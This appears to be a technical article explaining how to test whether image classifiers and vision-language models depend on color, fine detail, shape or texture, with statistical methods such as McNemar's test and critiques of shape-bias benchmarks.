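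McNemar's test asks whether the changes lean in one direction more than chance would explain. It ignores the 840 images whose status stayed the same. If the transformation had no net effect on accuracy, the other 160 would split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. The formula, as Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give it, is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

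(120 − 40)² / (120 + 40) = 6,400 / 160 = 40

By chance alone, a value above 3.84 would occur 5% of the time, and a value of 40 or more about once in 4 billion tests. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 5.6 to 10.4 points.

If as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, the test gives zero, however many change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes a compressed language model that got exactly as many questions right as the original on one set of questions, even though about 17% of the answers had gone from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

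The 40 images that became right make up 40% of the original errors, whereas only 13% of the originally correct images became wrong. In the two-clinic example, the 40 images might be eczema photographs whose yellowish cast had misled the network.

For small counts, Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version of the test. It uses the exact coin-toss calculation but counts only half the probability of a result exactly as lopsided as the observed one. In a medical example with seven changes one way and one the other, the exact test gave p = 0.070 and the mid-p test gave p = 0.039. All versions assume that the images are independent, so several photographs of the same patient should not count as separate cases.

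A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that the model ignores the property. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) considers two classifiers that disagree on 10% of items and whose true accuracies differ by 2 points. McNemar's test would detect this difference only about a quarter of the time with 500 items, but nearly 80% of the time with 2,000.

To support a claim of "no meaningful drop", the tester has to say in advance how large a drop would matter and then show that the true drop is probably smaller. Singh gives a formula for the number of items this takes. With 16% churn and a limit of 2 points in either direction, a test needs about 2,470 images for an 80% chance of supporting the claim, even if the true drop is zero, so 1,000 images would be too few.

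### Curves over strength and results per class

If a test transforms images at only one strength, the choice of strength can determine whether a model looks robust or dependent on the feature being disrupted. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled patches in grids of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.92, 0.55 and 0.07, while ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, scored 0.98, 0.86 and 0.35. The two networks look nearly equal on the 2 × 2 grid but very different on the 4 × 4 grid.

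The accuracy curves of two networks can also cross as the shuffling gets stronger. In the same study, networks trained from scratch kept less of their accuracy under light shuffling than networks pretrained on ImageNet, but in several cases they kept more under heavy shuffling. A test at only one strength could therefore have ranked either type of network higher, depending on the strength chosen.

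Averages over classes also hide differences. On ImageNet, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid hurt 88% of classes more than a bilateral filter did. Classes such as corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape, presumably because a patch of any of them still contains the characteristic pattern.

Per-class results also show how a model fails. With two equally common classes, 50% accuracy could mean that the model is guessing or that it gives every image the same answer. In the second case, accuracy is 100% on one class and 0% on the other. If the skin classifier called every gray photograph eczema, the tester would know that removing color had biased it toward that answer.

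### Choosing the test images

The test images should be a random sample that none of the models saw in training, with enough images from each class. Choosing images that one model already classifies confidently can bias a comparison with other models.

Suppose networks A and B each classify 80% of a random sample correctly. On images chosen because A classifies them confidently, A might score 100% and B 88%. If blurring reduces both scores to 70%, their relative accuracies (accuracy after blurring divided by accuracy before) are 0.70 and 0.80, and A looks more dependent on fine detail than B. Choosing images this way can also make A look less dependent on fine detail, because A has large margins on these images and they must be degraded more before its answers change. The selected images may also be rich in whatever property A uses.

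Burgert and colleagues used a ResNet-50's confidence to select most of the images for their comparison with people. Their standard ResNet-50 was the most accurate of the twelve networks on the unaltered images, at 95.4%, but the least accurate on the full ImageNet validation set, at 74.2%. The selection probably helped it, because using 16 broad categories instead of 1,000 classes would not obviously move the weakest network to first place on its own. Its relative accuracies are therefore not strictly comparable with those of the other networks.

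Keeping only the images that every model gets right removes this advantage, but those images are unusually easy, and the transformation can't correct any wrong answers because there are none to begin with. A random sample is the better basis for the main result, with the images every model gets right as a secondary check.

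## Testing color with grayscale, channel changes and color jitter

Grayscale conversion is the usual first test for color, but it keeps brightness, and things that differ in color usually differ in brightness too. With the standard weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, pure red (255, 0, 0) and a dark green (0, 130, 0) both become a gray of 76, while a bright green (0, 255, 0) becomes 150.

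Grayscale conversion can mislead a tester in two ways. A uniformly red berry on dark green leaves vanishes in grayscale, so a model that misses it may have relied on the berry's outline rather than its color. On bright green leaves, the same berry becomes a dark spot on a lighter background, so a model that still finds it may be using the color difference, which is now a difference in brightness.

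Color casts also affect brightness. In the two-clinic example, suppose a patch of skin has the RGB value (200, 150, 130). A yellowish cast that lowers blue by 20% gives a gray value of 160, and a bluish cast that lowers red by 20% gives 151. A classifier that has learned to use overall brightness might still tell the clinics apart in grayscale.

### Equalizing brightness

The simplest remedy is to rescale every gray image to the same average brightness, which would remove the gap between 160 and 151. Histogram equalization goes further and gives every image nearly the same distribution of brightness. It ranks an image's pixels by gray value and respaces the values so that all levels from black to white are about equally common. The brightness order within each image stays the same, though, so the berry on bright leaves is still darker than the leaves.

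To remove that difference too, the tester has to match the brightness of the colors before converting. Multiplying the bright green by 0.51 gives (0, 130, 0), which has the same gray value as the red berry. The tester then compares the model's answers on this recolored picture with its answers on the gray version, which has the same brightness and differs only in color. Real berries and leaves stay visible in gray because they also have highlights, shadows and veins.

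In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) measured the effect of equalization. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object that have a typical color, such as yellow for bananas. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict that color from the internal features of a vision model whose weights stayed fixed. They tested the probe on kinds of object it had not seen in training.

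With the largest of four DINOv2 models, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, the probe's accuracy was 80.6% on color images, 51.8% on grayscale images and 48.0% on grayscale images with equalized brightness. Across the four model sizes, equalization lowered grayscale accuracy by 3.8 to 5.0 points. Part of that drop presumably occurred because the probe could no longer use brightness as a proxy for color, but equalization also distorts shading and may have made some objects harder to recognize.

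Always guessing the most common color would score only 14%, so the probe still had plenty of information that predicted color. To test whether this was leftover surface color, Chen and colleagues used pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue strawberry. After grayscale conversion and equalization, a probe for the color actually in the picture did little better than guessing, but a probe for the object's typical color still worked. An object's shape and texture are apparently enough to suggest its usual color. A model that answers "yellow" when asked about a gray banana may therefore have recognized the banana, so its answer is not evidence that color survived the conversion.

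### Operations that change color without removing all of it

Other operations give the image wrong or weaker colors. Most of them also change its brightness, as the example of a pure red pixel shows:

| Operation | Red (255, 0, 0) becomes | Gray value (76 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Channel shuffle that moves red to green | (0, 255, 0) | 150 |
| Red channel set to zero | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Red channel set to a mean of 124 | (124, 0, 0) | 37 |
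| Hue rotation by 180° | (0, 255, 255) | 179 |
| Saturation halved | (166, 38, 38) | 76 |

Only the change in saturation preserves the gray value. For the other operations, the tester can convert both the original and the altered image to gray and run the model on each. If the model gives different answers for the two gray versions, the change in brightness alone can affect its answer.

*Channel shuffling* swaps the red, green and blue values in the same way at every pixel. White, gray and black pixels don't change, and regions that differed in color usually still differ. A model that uses color only to separate an object from its background may therefore still work on images with shuffled channels but fail on grayscale ones. If a model relies on particular colors, such as the red of inflamed skin, both operations should reduce its accuracy.

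*Removing one channel* requires choosing a replacement value. Many networks trained on ImageNet subtract the training data's average blue value, 0.406 on a scale from 0 to 1, from each blue value and divide the result by 0.225. Setting blue to zero gives the picture a heavy yellow tint, and the network receives −1.8 at every pixel, the lowest possible blue input. Setting blue to the average gives the network 0, which is far less extreme.

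The result also depends on which average the tester uses. The yellowish pictures in the two-clinic example have a low average blue value. Replacing each picture's blue channel with that picture's own average keeps this part of the cast, while using the average over the whole dataset removes it. Either way, the red and green channels still contain most of the shape and texture and some of the color, so a small drop in performance after removing one channel doesn't show that the model doesn't need color.

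*Hue rotation* treats hue as an angle on a color wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°, and adds the same angle to every pixel's hue. Programs usually do this in HSV (hue, saturation, value). The rotation keeps value fixed, but value is only the largest of the red, green and blue channels, so brightness can still change. For example, rotating pure yellow by 180° gives pure blue and lowers the gray value from 226 to 29. Rotating in a color space with a separate lightness axis, such as CIELAB, avoids most of this change, although some of the new colors may fall outside the range a screen can show.

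*Saturation scaling* moves each channel value x toward or away from the pixel's gray value g:

new value = g + s(x − g)

At s = 1 the image is unchanged, and at s = 0 it is gray. Testing values in between shows how the model's results change as color is removed. Some programs reduce saturation in HSV instead, where zero saturation sets all three channels to the value of the largest. Pure red, green and blue then all turn white, so the tester should check which formula the software uses.

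*Color jitter* changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by random amounts. It is a poor diagnostic test because a drop in accuracy could come from any of the four. People mainly use it in training, to make a model less sensitive to differences in lighting and cameras.

### Object and face recognition in grayscale

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) was an early comparison of how well networks and people recognize grayscale images. Three networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) and three human observers sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. The observers saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing. When the photographs were in grayscale instead of color, accuracy fell by an average of 4.81% for the networks and 1.88% for the observers.

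The drop was statistically significant for all three networks but not for the observers on average. However, each observer saw only 640 pictures per condition, so chance alone can shift one person's result by about two points. The experiment is better evidence that color has a small effect on these networks than that networks and people differ.

Face recognition seems to need color even less. In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) tested two face matchers, programs that score how similar two face photographs are. They scored pairs of color photographs, then converted both photographs in each pair to grayscale and scored them again. The color and grayscale scores had a correlation of about 0.97 for one matcher and 0.96 for the other. Correlation alone could miss a uniform drop in the scores, but the plotted points clustered around the line where both scores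 are equal. Any shift that grayscale causes in both photographs may cancel out, so comparing a color photograph with a grayscale one would be a harder test.

One possible explanation is that the training data include gray images. Training a network to match gray and color pictures of the same person could teach it to ignore color. In three popular collections of face photographs, Bhatta and colleagues found that 6% to 8% of the images were already gray and 34% to 60% of the people had at least one gray picture. To check whether this explained their results, they removed the gray images from one collection and trained networks on either the remaining color images or gray copies of them.

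On test sets made up mostly of color photographs, ResNet-101 did about equally well whether it was trained on color or grayscale images. The shallower ResNet-18 did significantly worse when trained on grayscale. The proposed explanation is that shallow networks depend more on simple features such as color because they have less capacity to learn complex ones. For deep networks, the result shows that training on color images adds little over training on grayscale. It does not directly show how a network trained only on color images would handle grayscale ones.

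Faces may be a special case, because lighting and cameras make one person's skin color vary widely from photograph to photograph. Color is more informative in some other tasks. Burgert and colleagues, for example, found that color mattered more for medical images than for everyday photographs or satellite images.

Testers can also measure how far grayscale moves an image's embedding, the list of numbers that a model such as CLIP uses to represent the whole image. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) did this for two collections of paintings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between a painting and its gray version was 0.90 in one collection and 0.89 in the other. Grayscale changed the embeddings more than shrinking the paintings from 336 to 168 pixels and enlarging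 them again (0.93 in both collections), but less than shrinking them to 112 pixels (0.86 and 0.87).

Asperti concludes that color plays a fairly limited role in CLIP's representation. But the paintings had little color to begin with, since brown and gray accounted for about 85% of the dominant colors in one collection and 87% in the other. The embeddings of more vivid pictures might shift further when color is removed. Even a small shift can matter a great deal if it is in the direction that separates two classes, such as lemons and limes, and average similarity does not measure direction.

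### Vision-language models

Vision-language models add a complication, because they can often answer a question about an image without seeing it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three fairly small open models on 42,078 questions from 12 benchmarks. They gave each model the original images, gray images, images so blurred that outlines disappeared, and no images at all. All figures are percentages:

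| Model | Original accuracy | Gray | Heavy blur | No image | Answers changed by gray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 65.0 | 61.1 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.1 | 63.7 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 16.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 54.7 | 51.8 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 10.4 |

Grayscale lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points. The right baseline for judging this drop is accuracy without an image, which plays the same role as chance level in the corrected ratio. For the 3B model, the image raised accuracy by 30.2 points, and removing color took away 3.9 of them, or 13%. For the other two models, it took away 14% and 15% of the gain. Grayscale also changed far more answers than the drop in accuracy suggests.

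These benchmarks mix questions that depend on color with many that don't. In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on the two kinds separately. They converted the images to gray for questions about color, such as which object is red or how much of a picture is blue. Accuracy fell in most tasks, as expected, but most models did better with gray images on color illusions and camouflaged animals.

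They infer that color misleads models in those two tasks. This is plausible for camouflage, where an animal's color matches its surroundings but its outline may not. The evidence from the illusions is weaker. Most models got only 30% to 50% of those questions right to begin with, and each question has three to six options, so many of the answers may have been guesses.

Liang and colleagues rotated the hue of images by 90°, 180° or 270° and asked questions whose answers don't depend on color. They recolored the whole image, only the object the question asked about, or only the largest unrelated region, which gave nine altered versions of each of 493 images. People removed changes that looked unnatural or were too slight to notice. A model got credit for an image only if it answered correctly on the original and every altered version.

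The best open model, InternVL2.5-78B, earned credit for 86.2% of the images, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, earned credit for 46.2%. GPT-4o's score rose to 69.9% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, which suggests that much of the instability came from how it answered rather than from its visual perception. The scoring rule also penalizes occasional errors heavily. A model that is right 95% of the time on each version could score anywhere from about 60%, if its errors are independent, to 95%, if they always fall on the same images. A low score may therefore reflect general unreliability as well as sensitivity to color.

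### Removing color compared with removing detail

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, compared the two losses in pictures that contradict what a model would expect. In one, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They measured the margin, which is the model's raw score for the answer that fits the image ("eagle") minus its raw score for the expected answer ("parrot"). LLaVA-NeXT answered "eagle" for the original picture but "parrot" when they turned only the eagle gray.

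With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, graying the surprising object lowered the margin by 0.94, graying everything else lowered it by 0.48, and graying an area of the same size elsewhere lowered it by 0.04. Blurring the object lowered it by 1.91, about twice as much as graying it. This suggests that the model depended more on the object's detail than on its color, but the two edits weren't matched in strength.

A count across nine models supports this. Graying the whole image changed the margin by at least 0.5 for 145 to 226 pictures, depending on the model, while a strong blur did so for 240 to 279. Color still mattered in many of the pictures, so the small average drops on general benchmarks may understate its role when an image is surprising. Vankadaru and DuTell tested three models on ordinary photographs with yes-or-no questions and found that graying the object had only about as much effect as graying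 everything else.

To find where in the network the lost evidence had its effect, they also ran a model on the original picture and overwrote its internal values, a few layers at a time, with values from the edited copy. The evidence was at the positions that represent the image in the early layers, and at the position where the model produces its answer in later layers. With grayscale, this shift came between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. With blur, it came 1 to 9 percentage points earlier in all nine models, though the difference was statistically clear in only five. Evidence about color may therefore reach the answer a little later than evidence about shape, but they did not test this explanation directly.

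### Why a model trained with color jitter can pass

Converting images to grayscale may not lower a model's performance at all if its training included gray or strangely colored images. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) show in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* that this result can be misleading. They trained two versions of SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, one on unaltered images and the other on images with strong random color jitter. The jitter rotated the hue by up to 180° in either direction and multiplied the saturation by a factor between 0 and 4.

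On one set of simulated tasks, grayscale cut the success rate of the version without jitter from 81.2% to 0.0%, while the version with jitter went from 79.4% to 80.1%. The version with jitter was the better model for these tasks because they rarely required the robot to tell objects apart by color alone.

Watanabe and colleagues then trained models for a real robot arm, again with and without color jitter, and tested them on picking up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. The model trained without jitter succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials, and the model trained with jitter in 48.8%. In about 90% of its failures, the model trained with jitter grasped an object of the wrong color. Random hue rotation had made red balls appear in every possible color during training, so hue no longer reliably indicated which ball the instruction meant.

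A third version was trained with the same jitter but without the hue rotation. It succeeded in 95.0% of the trials and never grasped the wrong color. It would probably pass a grayscale test too, because the saturation factor could fall close to zero, so it had seen nearly gray images in training. A model could therefore pass a grayscale test whether it uses color well or can't use it at all. The results for a second robot model, π0.5, are less informative because all three of its versions succeeded in only 40% to 51% of the trials with the two balls.

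A pass shows only that the model doesn't need color for the images in the test. To find out more, the tester needs images in which color alone determines the correct answer, like the two balls, or in which the suspected color cue is paired with the wrong class, like the skin pictures with swapped color casts.

Training with random grayscale also makes a drop in accuracy on gray images easier to interpret. If a model saw many gray images in training and still loses accuracy on them, the cause is more likely the missing color than unfamiliarity.

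### Classes that a small average drop can hide

Suppose a classifier has 100 equally common classes and correctly classifies 90% of the images in each. When the images are converted to grayscale, accuracy stays at 90% for 95 classes but falls to 30% for the other five. Average accuracy falls only three points, to 87%, which hides the large drop in those five classes. That drop is the result the tester most needs to see if the five classes are fruits that differ mainly in ripeness, or rashes that differ mainly in redness.

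The tester should list the drop in accuracy for each class and check which wrong answers replace the right ones. If the model labels most grayscale limes as lemons, it was probably using color to separate the two. If the wrong answers are spread over many unrelated classes, the conversion may have disrupted recognition more generally. With only a few dozen images per class, some classes will show a large drop by chance, so the tester should retest the worst ones on new images.

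## Testing shape against texture with style transfer

No formula removes an object's texture and leaves its shape intact, as grayscale conversion does with color. In the best-known test of shape against texture, the tester therefore shows a model a *cue-conflict image*, which combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, and records which class the model picks.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) made this test famous. One of its images had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw a cat, but ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

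The researchers had also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain little or no texture. Networks recognized these much less well than people did, but this may only be because such images were unfamiliar to the networks. Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they look more like photographs.

### How style transfer makes the images

The images come from neural style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) describe in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. It can repaint a photograph in the style of a painting, or a cat in the texture of elephant skin. It needs a trained convolutional network, whose weights stay fixed:

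1. Run the cat photograph through the network and store the feature maps of a late layer. Each map holds one filter's response at every location, so together they record what is where.
2. Run the elephant-skin picture through the network. For several layers, compute how strongly each pair of filters responds at the same locations.
3. Start a new image from random noise.
4. Adjust its pixels step by step until its late feature maps resemble the cat's and its filter correlations resemble those of the elephant skin.

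The correlations in step 2 form a table called a *Gram matrix*. If F_ik is the response of filter i at location k, and the layer has M locations, the entry for filters i and j is:

G_ij = F_i1 × F_j1 + F_i2 × F_j2 + … + F_iM × F_jM

Suppose one filter detects stripes and another detects orange, and the layer has four locations. If both filters respond with (1, 0, 1, 0), the matrix entry for the pair is 2. If the orange filter instead responds with (0, 1, 0, 1), the entry is 0. Rearranging the four locations would not change the matrix, so it records whether stripes and orange occur together but not where.

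Step 4 minimizes a weighted sum, which *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) gives as:

total loss = α × content loss + β × style loss

The content loss is the squared difference between the new image's late feature maps and the cat's. The style loss is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of the new image and the elephant skin, summed over the layers. Raising β relative to α makes the texture stronger and the shape fainter.

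According to *Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations* (2018), the original style transfer method takes content from one fairly late layer and style from five layers, from the start of the network to near its end. Early filters respond to color, and late ones can respond to whole parts of objects, so the "style" it transfers includes more than texture.

### People and networks on 1,280 images

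Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They added 48 texture pictures, three per category. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no characteristic surface, so the bottle textures were pictures crowded with bottles. All four networks in the study classified all of these pictures correctly.

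The test set had 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture categories were the same. Ten people saw each image as briefly as in the earlier grayscale experiment and clicked on one of 16 category icons. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's classes into the same 16 categories.

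The result is a score called *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither category, and there can be many of them. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that their own ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 11.7% of the images and the texture answer for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%, and the other 39.9% of the images had no effect on the score.

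To test whether ResNet-50 could learn to rely on shape, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of one of 79,434 paintings, chosen at random, so that texture no longer predicted the class. They used a different, faster style-transfer method than the one used for the test images, which makes it less likely that the network only adapted to one method's artifacts. After training on these images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%.

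Repainting removed most of the class information in small patches. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. This fell to 10.0% when the researchers trained and tested the same design on stylized pictures. The accuracy of an unrestricted ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

### Training images and augmentation as causes

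The jump from 22% to 81% suggests that the preference for texture comes from the training images rather than the network's design. Hermann and colleagues checked this with pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their design does not prevent them from learning shape.

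One cause of texture bias was random cropping, a standard step in training. Programs usually crop each training photograph at random, sometimes keeping as little as 8% of it, and enlarge the crop to full size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no complete outline, which makes texture the more dependable cue. Training with central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% and also moved three other networks toward shape.

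They then added other changes to the training images one after another. Each row of the table includes the changes above it, and all figures are percentages:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Color distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Blur and noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
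| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| More images altered, longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the score did not rise only because the network had become worse at texture. Ordinary accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Part of the gain from color distortion may have little to do with shape, since style transfer copies the texture's color along with the texture, and a network trained on distorted colors relies less on that color.

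The type of network and the training task mattered less. Replacing convolution with a form of local attention changed the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. A network trained without labels using SimCLR reached 37.0%, but one trained with labels on similarly altered images reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage.

A network with a low shape bias can still represent shape internally. Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 that rarely classified conflict images by shape, then trained a linear classifier on its internal features. Using the features from just before the network averages them over the image, the classifier could identify the shape category of 66.2% of the conflict images and the texture category of 80.9%, where guessing would give 6.25%.

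### Does shape bias make a network more robust?

Networks trained partly on stylized pictures also performed better on pictures with noise, fog and other damage. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to the networks' greater use of shape, since noise disturbs fine texture more than outlines.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues separated the two effects in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021). They trained a small ResNet on several kinds of altered images from 20 ImageNet classes, then continued training on a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs. Edge maps contain outlines and no texture, so training on them should improve robustness a great deal if shape bias causes robustness.

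| Altered training images | Shape answers (of 100) | Texture answers (of 100) | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps produced more shape answers than training with stylized photographs, but the resulting network did slightly worse on damaged images than one trained on photographs alone. The most robust network gave relatively few shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization acts as strong data augmentation: the network sees each object in many styles and learns features that stay useful when its appearance changes, whether or not those features are shapes. The test used only 100 images, so the counts are rough, but the pattern also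 held with 200 classes and larger networks.

In the original study's networks, too, a stronger shape bias did not go with a lower corruption error. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but its corruption error was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Training on stylized and ordinary pictures together lowered the error to 69.3. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured the shape bias of this jointly trained network at only 37%.

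Geirhos and colleagues gave another version, which they named Shape-ResNet, a final round of training on ordinary photographs. It had an error of 73.8 and beat the standard network at both classifying and locating objects. Its shape bias was 23%, about one point above the standard network's.

### Objections to the images

Burgert and colleagues argue that the texture in these images also contains color and pieces of shape, as one would expect from the layers that style transfer uses. In a picture of a boat with the texture of chairs, for example, parts of chairs remain visible. A network that labels the picture "chair" may have used a chair's leg or color rather than its texture.

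The style loss also covers every location in the picture, so a clock texture fills the white background around an airplane as well as the airplane itself. A network that adds up evidence from all locations then gets evidence for a clock from the whole picture, but for an airplane from only one region.

One of the original control experiments supports this objection. Geirhos and colleagues filled black silhouettes with textures and left the background white, and the networks' preference for texture weakened. Silhouettes lack an object's inner contours, which should have made shape harder to use, so the empty background is a plausible reason for the change.

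Another objection is that the human score may overstate people's preference for shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them toward shape when they were unsure. They may also have chosen shape because they could not identify some of the textures. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to identify both categories in each conflict image, the participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

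Burgert and colleagues also distinguish between preferring a cue and depending on it. Suppose a network adds up points for each class. A cat's shape adds 4 points to "cat" and its fur adds 5, while elephant skin adds 5 points to "elephant". Given a cat with elephant skin, the network answers "elephant" by 5 to 4. If every class works this way, the network's shape bias is zero. But if a tester smooths away the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape still adds 4 points and no other class has any, so the network still answers "cat".

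This network classifies by texture whenever texture and shape conflict, but it can always classify a normal picture without using texture. Real networks may be more like this than the original scores suggest, since a standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues weakened texture directly.

### Objections to the score

Kim and colleagues also object to the formula. A model that gives the shape answer for 8% of images and the texture answer for 2% has a shape bias of 80%. So does a model with 80% and 20%, although it recognizes ten times as many images. The score can also rise when a model gets worse at texture without getting better at shape.

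They also complain that the test considers only a limited set of labels. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and the test has no rabbit category, the tester records "cat". With the full set of labels, the convolutional networks they tested picked the right shape label for only 4% of the conflict images and the right texture label for 21%. With the restricted set, these figures rose to 20% and 30%.

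Restricting the labels affects such counts more than it affects some of the published scores. For the standard ResNet-50, shape bias is 22% with the restricted labels and a little under 20% with the full set.

### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate images. It has 6,000 images, 300 in each of 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as cheetah or strawberry.

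To make a shape image, a program cuts out the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it takes patches from inside the object, where no outline is visible, and rearranges them. People then removed the images that came out badly.

The score uses the rank of the correct label among all the labels the model can give:

sensitivity = average of 1 / rank

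If the correct label ranks first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Each model gets one sensitivity for shape and another for texture. The preference score is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. The separate values are also reported, so readers can distinguish a weak model from a strong one with the same preference score.

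The new images are much easier to recognize. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images with their first guess, compared with 4% and 21% for the older conflict images. People also agreed with one another more. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the conflict images. This comparison slightly favors the new set, because people had to name only one category per image instead of two.

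BagNets provide a good check because their design limits how much shape they can use. The version with 9-pixel patches had a sensitivity of 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, roughly as expected. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it handled the two kinds of image about equally well, even though it relies strongly on texture when shape and texture conflict.

The two tests' results differ most for adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. The ResNet-50 trained with the strongest version of one such method had a shape bias of 74% on the conflict images, but its shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS was 0.43, lower than the standard network's. Kim and colleagues see this as evidence for their test, because they expected adversarial training not to change the balance between shape and texture. That expectation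 is open to question, so the difference does not show which test is right.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that REFINED-BIAS's contour drawings may miss three-dimensional form, that its texture images retain some impression of shape, and that 20 categories are few. The results also depend heavily on which categories are chosen. When they repeated the comparison with less distinctive categories, training methods meant to encourage reliance on shape no longer had a statistically clear effect.

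White contours on black also look very different from photographs, the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. The shape images and the texture images show different categories, so a gap between the two sensitivities may partly reflect which objects are easier to recognize. Most importantly, a model that can recognize an object from its contours alone may not rely on them when color and texture are present too.

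### What the conflict images can still measure

The older test still shows which cue a network follows when both are present, which separate images can't show. It is most useful for comparing networks on the same images. The ResNet-50 that scored 22% and the one that scored 81% were tested with the same leaking colors and textured backgrounds, so these flaws cannot explain the difference, which arose because training changed which cue the network tends to follow.

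The absolute scores are less reliable. A shape bias of 22% does not mean that texture accounts for 78% of a network's decisions on ordinary photographs, and the gap between networks and people depends partly on the strength of the texture in the images. Testers who use the conflict images should report the shares of shape answers, texture answers and answers that match neither, because shape bias alone does not show how often the model recognized either the shape or the texture.

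### Vision-language models and prompts

A tester can ask a vision-language model for the shape or the texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such models the conflict images with a list of the 16 categories and asked which option best described each image. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most models scored higher than CLIP (roughly 60%), whose image encoder many of them use, and all scored far below people.

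The researchers then told the models to identify either the shape or the texture. Asking for shape often had little effect, while asking for texture had more. The researchers also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the scores of earlier prompts as feedback. One model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, had a shape bias of 49% with the best prompt for texture and 72% with the best prompt for shape. The share of images it recognized hardly changed.

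The search used the same images as the final measurement, so the prompts may work less well on new images. A better search might also find stronger prompts. People can't switch freely between the cues either. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and name the texture, shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%.

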